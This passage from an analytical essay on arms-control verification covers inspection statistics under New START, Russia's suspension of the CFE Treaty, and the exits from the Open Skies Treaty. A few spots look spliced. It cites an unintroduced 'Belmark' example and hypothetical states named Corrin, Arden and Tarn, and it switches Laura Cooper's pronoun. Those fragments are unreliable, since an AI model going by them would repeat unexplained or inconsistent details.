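In *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010), DeSutter also argued that the new treaty was much less verifiable than START I and that the United States would know significantly less about Russian missiles under it. John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, took a similar view at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Independent Analyses of the New START* (2010), citing the loss of the Votkinsk monitors, the cut in telemetry and the smaller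 number of inspections. New START's telemetry exchange covered at most five launches a year, and only if both sides agreed.

The Arms Control Association's *Latest Critique of New START Verification Misses Mark* replied that DeSutter was confusing intelligence with verification. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles, so checking its limits did not require telemetry. This is a fair answer to the claim that the treaty was unverifiable, but it does not refute her point about knowledge. The United States had learned a great deal from telemetry about how Russian missiles worked, and some of the access that ended in December 2009 never came back, even after New START closed the gap.

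### Senator Bond and the ten inspections

The most serious dissent came from Kit Bond, the Republican vice chairman of the intelligence committee, who had reviewed the secret intelligence on monitoring the treaty. In his speech *New START Treaty* (2010), he said there was "no doubt" in his mind that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

Bond's argument starts with the change in counting rules. Under START I, analysts could count missile launchers by satellite and multiply by the number of warheads assigned to each type. Under New START, a missile could carry any number of warheads it had room for, and satellite images can't show how many are inside. The United States would have to rely on inspectors, who could check warheads at most ten times a year. Bond said these inspections would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. He added that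 Russia had obstructed some warhead inspections under START I and might do so again.

He added that even a successful inspection would prove little. If inspectors found a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, Russia could call it a mistake, and its total might still be under the limit of 1,550. Russia could also prepare to exceed the limit without breaking any rule. It could test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one, and store the other five nearby.

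The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* answered that he had misunderstood what the inspections were for. Russia had to declare the warheads on its whole force, and the inspectors were there to test those declarations. For this purpose the number of checks matters much more than the fraction of the force they cover. If *p* is the share of missiles that carry more warheads than declared and inspectors check *n* missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is

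1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is the same calculation as for Belmark's missiles, extended to smaller and larger amounts of cheating:

| Share of missiles overloaded | No checks | 10 checks (one year) | 30 checks (three years) | 100 checks (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 0% | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 0% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

The size of the force barely affects the chance of catching a cheat. If one in ten missiles is overloaded, ten checks will find at least one of them about 65 percent of the time, whether Russia has 400 missiles or 4,000. Bond's figure of 2 to 3 percent is therefore accurate but a poor guide to that chance.

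The table does support him on small violations. Suppose Russia has 400 missiles and puts five extra warheads on one in 50 of them, for a total of 40 extra warheads on eight missiles. A year of inspections would probably miss the violation, but 40 warheads is less than 3 percent of the 1,550 limit. To add 200 warheads in the same way, Russia would have to overload 40 missiles and would then have about a two-in-three chance of being caught in the first year.

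These figures depend on three assumptions, none of which is quite true: that every missile is equally likely to be picked, that inspectors can count the warheads correctly, and that Russia cannot remove the extra ones before inspectors arrive. Some of the ten visits might also go to bomber bases, and if only eight went to missiles, the 65 percent would fall to 57. Inspectors cannot reach submarines at sea or mobile missiles on patrol, so Russia could try to keep its overloaded missiles away from base. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought this would be hard to keep up, because crews need training and equipment needs maintenance. Inspectors would also have a list of serial numbers and could notice if the same missiles were always missing.

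A bad result would also be hard to interpret. The committee acknowledges in its report that if Russia had declared some missiles of one type with few warheads and others with many, a single mismatch would be weak evidence of systematic cheating. Several mismatches would be stronger evidence, but proving cheating would still be hard. The committee also concedes that determining Russia's exact number of deployed warheads would remain difficult. Bond and the treaty's supporters held similar views on this narrow question.

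They disagreed more about how much certainty the United States needed. The committee used a Reagan-era standard, which treats verification as good enough if it detects a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, judged that Russia could not cheat on that scale, partly because American submarines at sea would survive however many extra warheads Russia had. In response, Bond questioned the treaty's value if no amount of Russian cheating would matter militarily.

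That question is a stronger objection to the warhead limit than to the inspections. During the gap, there were no American inspectors to find an unexpected warhead on a Russian missile. Bond accepted that the United States could generally monitor Russia better with the treaty than without it, although he thought the benefit might be "insignificant or only modest" in some important respects. He said that if information was the main attraction, the two countries could have agreed to share it under a much simpler arrangement with no limits on weapons. The Bush administration had suggested something similar before START I expired, but Russia had held out for a binding treaty.

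## The CFE Treaty: Russia stops its data in 2007, NATO stops in 2011

Russia stopped reporting on its forces and admitting inspectors under the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007, but NATO members kept sending Russia their own data until November 2011. For almost four years, Russia could therefore read its rivals' declarations without providing its own. When START I expired, by contrast, the United States and Russia lost access to each other's forces on the same day.

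### What the members showed one another

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Paris in November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. By 2007, 22 of its 30 members belonged to NATO.

Every December the members exchanged figures for their forces as of the coming 1 January. During the year they had to report permanent changes in the structure of their forces, and any change of 10 percent or more in the weapons assigned to a unit. Russia had to submit further reports on its "flanks", the northern and southern parts of the treaty area, where special limits applied.

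The first data exchange took place the day before the signing. Janet Andres, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, recalls that the Soviet list was tens of thousands of weapons shorter than NATO's delegates had expected. The Soviet military had moved about 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. Western governments had noticed some of this movement, but they learned how large it was only from the Soviet declaration, which was meant to keep the numbers down. Seven months later Moscow agreed to destroy at least 14,500 of those weapons.

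Inspectors could arrive within 48 hours of giving notice. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) summarises the inspection rules, under which a host could refuse a visit to a declared site only if it would have too many teams in the country at once. Each member had to accept a quota of inspections, and Belarus accepted extra ones if the visitors paid. *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, a U.S. government fact sheet from January 2008, gives a total of more than 5,500 inspections.

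NATO members divided their inspections among themselves and often took along officers from other allies. A small country with no spy satellites could therefore send someone to look at a Russian base. START I, by contrast, mainly served two countries with large intelligence services.

### Four years of one-sided data

The treaty let members withdraw at 150 days' notice but did not provide for suspension. Russia gave the same notice in July 2007 and then suspended the treaty anyway. The Foreign Ministry said in a statement, reprinted in WPS's *On CFE once again*, that Russia would stop providing information and accepting inspections, and would also stop carrying out its own.

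NATO had already discussed its response at a meeting on 15 November, described in the U.S. Mission to NATO's *CFE* (2007), a confidential cable that later leaked. The United States proposed taking the "high road" and continuing to supply data and accept inspections. Canada had first been inclined to withhold its data from Russia, on the principle of reciprocity, but came to support the U.S. proposal. Germany wanted a response based on costs and benefits. Most allies agreed to carry on, though many thought they could do so only for a very short time.

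The treaty's NATO members kept sending Russia their data for four years. In December 2008, according to a US cable published by Scoop, the United States, the other NATO members of the treaty, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine all sent their data to every member, including Russia. A year later the U.S. State Department (2009) proposed sending the data again, with a warning that this would be difficult to continue without some progress. David Lidington, Britain's Europe minister, later said that Britain had kept fulfilling its obligations since December 2007. Russia would therefore have received British data in four December exchanges in a row.

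Russia sent very little back. A US cable hosted by Armeniapedia mentions a one-page summary of Russian data for 2009, whereas a full exchange would have listed the forces unit by unit. When asked about the total for the Leningrad Military District, which borders Finland and Estonia, a Russian delegate explained that it left out the division at Pskov.

Russia also refused inspections. Some NATO members tested the suspension by requesting them, and Boese reported in *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* in spring 2008 that Russia had turned down every request. By the end of November 2010, it had rejected 90 requests. No other member of the treaty followed Russia's example, not even its close ally Belarus.

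The imbalance was therefore in the data, which Russia still received but no longer supplied. Russia had no inspectors in NATO countries to check the figures, but it could compare them with its own intelligence. Lachowski (2009), in *The CFE Treaty One Year After Its Suspension*, judged that Russia was losing a great deal of insight into its neighbours' forces. At the time this was true of inspections but much less so of data, because, as he also noted, the other members were still fully carrying out the treaty.

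On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop sending Russia data and would refuse Russian inspections. Britain did the same. Lidington said in a statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2011), that 29 members could not keep meeting their obligations indefinitely while one did not. Army Technology reported that 14 other NATO countries had also agreed to stop. Russia had not been asking for inspections, so in practice it lost only the data.

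Moscow said it did not mind. The Foreign Ministry's *Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment* (2011) called the motives understandable and noted that Russia had never claimed a right to the data while withholding its own. In TASS's *Russia calm about U.S. CFE move*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov says the decision "has absolutely no meaning for us", because Russia got what it needed through other channels. He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but Russia kept its suspension in place, so the data cannot have been worth enough to make it reopen its own forces to inspection.

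Russia may also have kept receiving American data through Belarus after the cutoff. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*, Washington promised to keep carrying out the treaty with every member except Russia, so Belarus was still entitled to American data. In 2015, when Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group, it asked Belarus to represent it there. There is no public evidence that Belarus passed the data on. If it did, that might explain why John Erath, policy director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, says in the centre's *US, NATO Follow Russia in Dropping Out of Europe Arms Treaty* (2023) that Russia had still been receiving the other members' reports.

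### Baluyevsky's complaint about inspections

On 7 November 2007 General Yuri Baluyevsky, the chief of Russia's general staff, urged the lower house of parliament to approve the suspension. He said the treaty let the United States "constantly monitor Russian troops" and their readiness in European Russia. The U.S. Embassy Moscow's *State Duma Votes Unanimously to Suspend CFE Treaty* (2007) reports that he also complained of 46 "intrusive" NATO inspections, but does not give the period. The deputies voted 418 to 0 in favour.

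Felgenhauer (2015), in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in Moscow*, argues that ending the inspections may have been the Kremlin's main aim. Baluyevsky's words support this, as do press reports, cited by Andres, that he initiated the exit. Petrov (2008), in *Conventional forces treaty a year after Russia's moratorium*, also complained of unequal access, saying that the Baltic states, which had never joined the treaty, refused to admit Russian inspectors while their own officers joined NATO teams visiting Russian units, including in Kaliningrad.

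Russia's official reasons were different, and none of its demands concerned inspections. The Foreign Ministry wanted compensation for NATO's enlargement, restraint in stationing troops abroad, and an end to the flank limits on Russian territory. It also wanted the Baltic states and Slovenia to join the treaty, and NATO to ratify the updated version signed in 1999. NATO refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

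The updated treaty is the best evidence against Felgenhauer's view. According to Andres, it would have required each member to accept more inspections and exchange more information. A government whose main aim was to keep inspectors out would be unlikely to spend years demanding such a treaty. Even if Russia made the demand in 2007 knowing that NATO would refuse, that would not explain why it had ratified the treaty in 2004. Russia also continued to admit foreign inspectors under the Vienna Document and observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty.

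The flank limits probably mattered more. They restricted where Russia could put heavy weapons on its own territory, including near Chechnya, where it had fought two wars. Baluyevsky complained about them in the same speech. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*, concludes that Russia left to keep its dominance over neighbouring countries, increasingly by stationing and using troops there.

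Secrecy and freedom of movement are hard to separate as motives, though. Russia's own data for 2007 showed that it was exceeding most of the flank limits then in force, so each report it sent was also evidence of a violation. The generals probably wanted the inspectors gone, but for the government as a whole, ending access looks more like a welcome effect of leaving than the main reason.

In SpaceWar's *Russian parliament votes freeze on CFE treaty*, Baluyevsky also calls the treaty's destruction a "massive, sensitive loss" for Europe's states. He told parliament that it would affect Russia less, but he was trying to persuade deputies that Russia would lose little by leaving, so his estimate deserves some suspicion. NATO kept sending data for the next four years, which reduced Russia's loss further.

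### The Vienna Document

Senator Bond suggested in 2010 that the United States and Russia could share information without limiting weapons. Europe already had such an arrangement for conventional forces. Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), governments exchange military data every year, accept inspections and give advance notice of large exercises. Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty did not affect the Vienna Document.

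NATO began using this substitute at once. The U.S. Mission to NATO's *RFG and Readout of VCC and VCC Experts Meeting* (2007) records that NATO's verification committee met a week after the suspension to share out the next year's inspections. The committee provisionally assigned CFE inspections in Russia, using the previous year's data because it had nothing newer. The United States also took the lead on a Vienna Document inspection in Russia. Russia went on to refuse all the CFE inspections, but NATO could still inspect under the Vienna Document.

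American diplomats described Russia's Vienna Document data for 2009 as significantly less detailed than CFE data. Russia also left out its BRM-1K armoured vehicles, though every other country that had them declared them as infantry fighting vehicles. Lachowski thought that neither the Vienna Document nor Russia's bilateral agreements could satisfactorily replace the CFE Treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the Vienna Document, the Open Skies flights and a separate global exchange of military data together provided enough transparency.

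Both judgements can be right, because they concern different forces. Russia was judging whether it could see enough of NATO, whose members debate their defence budgets in public. Lachowski was asking whether the arrangement could replace the CFE Treaty for everyone, including neighbours trying to learn what a Russian garrison contained.

### What NATO could no longer see

In its 2011 compliance report, the State Department assessed, as the Senate required, whether each member's violations were militarily significant. It found that none of them, including Russia's suspension, was significant for the United States or for NATO as a whole, but said the suspension had seriously undermined cooperation in Europe. This assessment was much milder than American officials' warnings about losing START I, although the department was not trying to win support for a treaty this time.

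The same report shows how the department managed without Russian CFE data. The department wanted to know whether Russia was within the higher flank limits in the updated treaty. Russian newspapers had reported in 2008 that two units had moved most of their heavy weapons into Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Data from the global exchange for January 2010 showed considerable equipment there, almost certainly from the same units. The department concluded that Russia was "likely" below the limits, if this information was accurate. A full CFE declaration and an inspection at the units' old bases could have removed much of the doubt.

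It is hardest to tell whether NATO missed anything more important in August 2008, when Russia fought Georgia eight months after the suspension. Felgenhauer argues that inspections could have given warning of Russia's preparations. A US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* shows that Russia had refused 11 inspections by 8 July, a month before the war.

Inspections might have helped, but only if a team had chosen the right base in the North Caucasus in the right few weeks. The United States had provisionally been allotted six inspections in Russia for the coming year, with up to four more if no other ally wanted them. Inspectors could not have seen much in the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, because Russia had been refusing inspections there for years, on the grounds that inspectors would not be safe. Russia was also supposed to report large changes in a unit's weapons, but a government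 planning an attack could leave them out.

The suspension also meant that a refused inspection no longer served as a warning. If Russia had still been accepting inspections normally, a sudden refusal near Georgia in July 2008 would have been a sign of trouble. But Russia had been refusing every CFE inspection since December 2007, so another refusal would not have stood out.

Petrov blamed the suspension for the war on different grounds, saying that Georgia had exploited it to buy more weapons than its quota allowed. But Georgia was still a full participant and sent its data to Russia that December. If Russia lacked a close view of Georgian bases, it was because Russia had chosen not to inspect anyone.

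Lachowski, writing five months after the war, found the timing striking but saw no hard evidence of a direct link between the suspension and the war. No NATO or allied government seems to have published an assessment of which Russian units or movements it lost sight of before the fighting, and Russia has not published an assessment of what it learned from four years of NATO data. Without such assessments, the claim that CFE inspections would have exposed the preparations is plausible but unproven.

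### How the substitute closed

Inspections under the Vienna Document continued until the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 10 January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect an area around Bryansk, near Russia's borders with Ukraine and Belarus. According to the U.S. State Department (2023), Russia agreed the next day but cancelled on 21 January, citing a new wave of COVID-19. On 3 February Belarus gave Latvia a similar excuse. When Ukraine formally asked about the military build-up, Russia replied that it was not carrying out any significant activity that it had to report.

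The rules required 42 days' notice for a concentration of 9,000 troops. Just before the invasion, the State Department counted 22 Russian battalion groups near Belgorod, each with about 750 soldiers, or some 16,500 troops. Russia had two more large concentrations, in Belarus and Crimea. On 24 February, the day of the invasion, Russia extended its pause in inspections to 21 March, and in May it made the pause indefinite. It had supplied data for 2022 but had not sent its 2023 figures by the end of that year.

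The United States could evidently count the Russian battalions without inspectors. Latvia, which has no spy satellites, needed the visit more. An inspection could also have produced evidence that could be shared with others. The cancellation was some evidence too, because unlike the refusals of 2008, it broke with a practice that Russia had followed for years, and it came when other countries were asking what Russian troops were doing near Ukraine.

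When Russia formally withdrew from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023, the only CFE access it still had to lose was whatever reached it through other members. It had refused inspections for almost 16 years, and the main NATO countries had stopped sending it data 12 years earlier. Erath described the implications of the withdrawal as "pretty much zero".

NATO's response to Russia's exit changed more. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2023) announced that the United States, in concert with its NATO allies, would suspend its CFE obligations towards every other member from 7 December. Until then, the treaty still gave the allies rights to data and inspections in countries such as Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus. In 2010 they had carried out ten inspections of Belarusian forces, five of them on paid visits. It is unclear how many such inspections still took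 place by 2023, particularly in Belarus, which had let Russia use its territory to invade Ukraine. But the right to request them lapsed with the suspension, 16 years after Russia had closed its own bases to inspectors.

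## The Open Skies Treaty: the American and Russian exits of 2020 and 2021

For 13 years after Russia closed its bases to CFE inspectors, NATO countries could still photograph those bases from the air. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in January 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, a few of its allies, such as Belarus, were still taking part and might have passed it data. The United States had many more allies in the Open Skies Treaty, and Russia said it was leaving partly because it feared they would send their pictures to Washington.

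### How a flight worked

Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, before either side had satellites, and the Soviet Union rejected them as espionage. When George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, both countries were already watching each other from space. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) notes that when the United States signed in 1992, most analysts expected the flights to add little to what satellites already supplied. Supporters thought the treaty would mainly benefit allies, most of whom had no satellites.

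Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year and could make the same number over other members. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* puts the annual quota at 42 flights for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus (which counted as one member) and 12 or fewer for each other member. In 2019, American crews made 18 flights over Russia and Russian crews made eight over the United States, according to Brookes's *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now* (2020).

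A visiting team had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. Inspectors from the host country then searched the aircraft for hidden sensors and nearly dismantled it in the process, according to *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019). The team submitted its planned route, which the host had about 24 hours to study before take-off. The host could ask for changes because of weather or flight safety, but it could not put any base off limits. Its officers flew on board, and a host that still had concerns could insist that the visitors use one of its aircraft.

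The treaty limited the cameras so that their pictures could distinguish a tank from a truck but not reveal sensitive details such as electronic equipment. It also allowed infrared sensors and radar, which would have helped at night and through cloud, but in 2021 members were still using only ordinary and video cameras. After a flight, the visiting and host countries both had the pictures, and any other member could buy a copy.

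Three days' notice gives a host time to call off an exercise or cover equipment. Bell and Wier reply that satellites follow predictable orbits, so a country gets three to four days' warning before one passes, but only a day's warning of an aircraft's route. An aircraft can also double back. The comparison slightly overstates the aircraft's advantage, because the host knows three days ahead that one is coming and can cover equipment at every important base.

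By October 2019 members had made about 1,500 flights, including more than 500 over Russia by the United States and its allies. The United States had made nearly three flights over Russia for every Russian flight over the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) reports that only 12 percent of Russia's flights went over American territory and most of the others went over Europe. NATO members had agreed not to inspect one another, so for them the treaty was mainly a way to look at Russia and Belarus.

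The United States said it left because of Russian violations. Since 2010 Russia had refused flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty forbids flights that close to the border of a country outside it, and Russia, unlike most of the world, considers the two regions independent countries. Since 2014 Russia had also limited each flight over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States responded to these restrictions by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. In September 2019 Russia refused part of a flight that would have passed over a large military exercise.

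The United States lost some access through these disputes, but it could still fly over most of Russia. In February 2020 Russia let an Estonian, Lithuanian and American team fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, slightly more than its own limit. The American exit therefore ended access that was still in use, unlike the exit from the INF Treaty, whose inspections had stopped 18 years before the United States left.

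### What Russia gained from its flights

In the years before the US exit, American officers argued mostly about what Russia learned from flying over the United States, and said much less in public about what their own side learned from flying over Russia.

Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, was the treaty's most senior military critic. In February 2015 he told a House committee that the treaty belonged to a different era, but offered to explain his concern only in a closed hearing. A year later Russia asked to replace the film cameras on its aircraft with digital ones. Stewart then testified that digital pictures, and what Russia could do with them, would give it "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. He called this a "significant advantage" and, Defense News reported,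 said he would "love to deny" Russia the flights.

Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, both played down the flights and warned about them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* quotes him in 2015 as saying that the flights did not significantly affect his command's capabilities and had not since 2002. But he warned in a letter to Congress, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee later cited, that the treaty had become "a critical component" of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. In February 2016 he told a House hearing that the flights worried him and that he had "respect for said treaty", according to Inside Defense. These statements can all be true, since Russia may have relied heavily on the flights without learning anything that made American nuclear forces much easier to attack.

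Two other commanders gave Congress opposite answers to the same written question in 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists. General Robin Rand, in charge of the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, feared that Russia would keep the raw digital files and sharpen the images beyond the treaty's limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, in charge of the Navy's submarine missiles, saw no significant concern. He wrote that the pictures were about as sharp as commercial satellite images and that the flights had "only incremental value" beyond Russia's other sources.

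Benedict is more convincing on sharpness. As Bell and Wier note, Russia could presumably apply the same processing to commercial satellite pictures. The American government had also examined the Russian camera and certified that it met the treaty's rules. But sharpness was only part of Stewart's complaint. The new cameras could take many more pictures, and a Russian crew could plan a route around its own questions without buying anything from a satellite company.

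In September 2017, Senator Tom Cotton asked General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether Russia, with its weaker satellites, benefited more from the flights than the United States did. Dunford said he found that argument "compelling", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Dunford*. But in the same exchange he said it would be best, on balance, for the treaty to continue, provided that Russia complied with it.

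His two answers are consistent, because a treaty can help Russia more than the United States and still help the United States. If the flights were worth five units to Russia and two to the United States, the United States would lose two by leaving. It would gain overall only if Russia's benefit from the flights had been harming it by more than that. Stewart thought the harm was large and Benedict thought it was small, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. According to the Arms Control Association, Christopher Ford, a State Department official, later accused Russia of collecting military intelligence on its flights, but declined to give details and conceded that this was "not a violation per se".

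On the day of Stewart's testimony in 2016, the State Department defended the treaty on other grounds, saying that it built confidence by letting all 34 members obtain information about one another's forces. At a U.S. House hearing in April 2021, Laura Cooper, a senior Pentagon official, said that the flights had "very limited intelligence value for the United States". Two weeks earlier, the Biden administration had warned allies against rejoining, so her testimony suited the government's position, but it also agrees with what most analysts had expected in 1992.

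Bell and Wier, who wanted the United States to stay, make the much larger claim that the aircraft had become the best available tool for photographing significant parts of Russia, but they do not say which parts. If they are right, the loss was larger than Cooper suggested, at least in places where cloud or awkward orbits hampered satellites. When START I lapsed, Feinstein and Chilton had said that the United States would lose sight of Russian forces. None of the other officials quoted here said that about leaving Open Skies.

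After the United States left, Russia could still fly over the roughly 35,000 American troops stationed in European countries that remained in the treaty. In August 2020, three months after the United States gave notice, Russia flew over Germany on a route that included the American air base at Ramstein, according to *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). That October, Russia shifted to Europe the flights it would have made over the United States. Democrats in Congress complained that the Pentagon had no agreements with its allies to warn American bases of approaching Russian aircraft.

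### Old aircraft and a $250 million bill

The United States used two converted Boeings from the 1960s for the flights, both in poor shape. Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, said the country failed to complete about a third of its scheduled missions over Russia in 2017. On one trip in 2016, an equipment fault forced an unplanned landing, and a cabin fire then forced a second. Representative Don Bacon, a former commander of the wing that flew the aircraft, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews too often spent three to five days at a Russian airfield waiting for a part.

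Some of the access had therefore already lapsed for lack of working aircraft. Mattis wanted to buy new ones, and Congress set aside nearly $150 million in 2018. Brookes puts the full cost of two new aircraft with digital cameras at about $250 million. Over 25 years that is $10 million a year, roughly equal to the existing programme's budget.

This saving is a benefit of leaving, but it is small for the Pentagon. The United States could also have avoided most of the expense without leaving, because members were allowed to fly on one another's aircraft and Germany was preparing a new one. The Air Force cancelled its replacement programme in July 2020, and by June 2021 both old aircraft had gone to a storage yard in Arizona.

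### Pictures that anyone could see

The treaty's supporters valued it more for evidence that governments could share than for secrets. Before publishing a spy satellite picture, a government has to consider what it reveals about the satellite, such as how sharp its camera is. This review can take a long time, and the government may decide not to publish. An Open Skies picture needs no such review, because every member already knows what the camera can do. Russia also cannot easily call a picture from a flight over its territory a fake, because Russian officers were on board and Moscow has its own copy.

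Bell and Wier add that many people still distrusted American intelligence after the false claims about Iraqi weapons. The dispute over the 9M729 missile had also shown how awkward secret evidence could be.

The best example comes from 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and massed troops near eastern Ukraine. Between March and July, by Brookes's count, members including Sweden, Ukraine and the United States made 22 flights over Ukraine and south-western Russia. A State Department official cited in Brookings' *The Case for Open Skies* counted almost a dozen flights by the United States and other NATO members that year and said they had produced valuable information. Some of these flights were outside the normal quotas because Ukraine had invited other members to fly over its territory, as any member could. Representative Jimmy Panetta later said the flights had confirmed the presence of thousands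 of Russian troops near the border.

European governments could share these pictures without asking an American agency to declassify them. A country such as Sweden could also take its own, which may matter more to a sceptical parliament than a briefing from Washington. The effect of the pictures is less clear. They may have helped persuade governments that the troops were there, but American satellites would have shown American officials the same thing.

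The flight of December 2018 is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. After Russian forces attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States flew over Ukraine at Kyiv's request. Bell and Wier describe the pictures as shareable and incontrovertible. Cooper, whose office had organised the flight, told the House that she was very proud of it but that the United States had not "necessarily been able to capitalize" on such opportunities. The aircraft arrived too late to photograph the attack, and the flight probably did more to show support for Ukraine than to prove anything. Since Ukraine was the host, Russian officers did not have to be on board.

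Shareable evidence is useful only if a government has something to prove and is ready to publish it. In 2014 the government had reasons to look and willing partners, but in 2018 it made little use of the pictures it had.

### The report Congress asked for

In section 1232 of the defence act for 2021, which became law on 1 January that year, Congress required a report by 1 March on how the United States would replace the intelligence, the contacts between armed forces and the diplomatic engagement that the treaty had provided. The report would have been the most direct official account of what the country lost by leaving.

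No public version of the report seems to have appeared, and it is unclear whether the administration ever delivered the report at all. Cooper's testimony, six weeks after the deadline, may be the closest thing to a public answer. In it, he covers intelligence in one sentence and does not discuss how other members would replace their pictures.

The Biden administration's decision not to rejoin is slight evidence that the exit had not badly hurt American intelligence, since serious harm would have given the new government a strong reason to look for a way back. Joe Biden had condemned the exit as a candidate. But on 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the wrong message, and on 27 May it told Moscow that the United States would stay out. The administration also faced a practical obstacle, since rejoining would probably have required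 the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas leaving had required a decision by the president and six months' notice.

Peter Jones, who had represented Canada in the treaty negotiations, had foreseen this problem. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that he suggested the other members stop the treaty's clock at one minute to midnight on 21 November 2020 and wait for Biden to cancel the exit. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea, but nothing came of it.

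### How an ally's data can undo a treaty

When the United States left, it lost the right to fly over other members and the right to buy pictures from their flights. But its allies in the treaty could still fly over Russia. One of them could have photographed a Russian missile base and quietly sent the United States a copy. The United States would then still have received pictures of Russia, even though Russia could no longer fly over American territory.

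Belmark could ask Corrin to promise not to share the pictures, but it couldn't check whether Corrin kept the promise, because copying a file leaves no trace that Belmark can inspect. Its only sure remedy is to leave the treaty too, and then Corrin and Arden both lose their view of Tarn. The more useful an ally's pictures are to the state that left, the stronger the rival's reason to cut them off, so relying on an ally may not prevent the loss for long.

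On 12 November 2020, before the American exit took effect, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay in the treaty only if the other members made two promises in writing. They had to agree not to send data from flights over Russia to the United States, and not to block Russian flights over American bases on their territory. In December Russia submitted a draft rule on data security to the treaty's commission in Vienna, which was due to discuss it on 25 January. President Vladimir Putin said publicly that he could not let NATO members fly over Russia and make everything available to the Americans.

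On 22 December, without waiting for the commission, Russia demanded that the other members accept its terms in legally binding form by 1 January. On 30 December, 16 European states, including France and Germany, rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia announced on 15 January that it would begin to withdraw, gave formal notice on 18 June, and left six months later, as Graef describes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

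A new guarantee not to share the pictures with the United States would probably have protected little. The treaty already restricted them to members, and the Carnegie Endowment argued that leaked pictures would have added little to what American satellites showed. That fits Cooper's low estimate of the flights' value to American intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment also argued that Moscow mainly cared about having the same status as Washington, and Rose Gottemoeller likewise thought that Russia wanted to show it would not be pushed around.

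*Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that Russia's chief delegate in Vienna claimed "clear evidence" that Washington had asked allies to sign papers promising to keep sending it data and to refuse flights over American bases. The other members denied this. Russia's suspicion was reasonable even if no such papers existed, because NATO allies routinely share intelligence with the United States.

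A group of 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers had feared the opposite imbalance. They warned in May 2020 that Russia would still be able to watch American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Both complaints rested on the same set of rights, which changed in two steps:

| Right under the treaty | Before the American exit | After the American exit | After the Russian exit |
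|---|---|---|---|
| American flights over Russia | Yes | No | No |
| Russian flights over the United States | Yes | No | No |
| Russian flights over American bases in Europe | Yes | Yes | No |
| European and Canadian flights over Russia | Yes | Yes, but Russia blocked them in practice | No |

Between the American and Russian exits, the treaty favoured the United States if its allies shared their pictures with it, and Russia if they did not. Nobody outside the allied governments could tell which was happening. Without waiting to find out, Russia stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made visits nearly impossible. When France asked to fly over Russia, Moscow refused. It officially cited the pandemic, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that it feared the pictures would reach Washington, according to Reif and Bugos (2021) in *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard*.

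Russia may also have wanted to hide its military preparations. It left the treaty just over two months before it invaded Ukraine, when its troops were already gathering near the border. But until late May 2021 it kept offering to reconsider if the United States came back, which would have meant American aircraft over western Russia again. The offer may have carried little risk, since Russia knew that the Senate could block an American return and refused to make one any easier. Each stage of Russia's exit followed from the American one, so there is no need to assume that Russia was planning for the war.

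### The build-up around Ukraine

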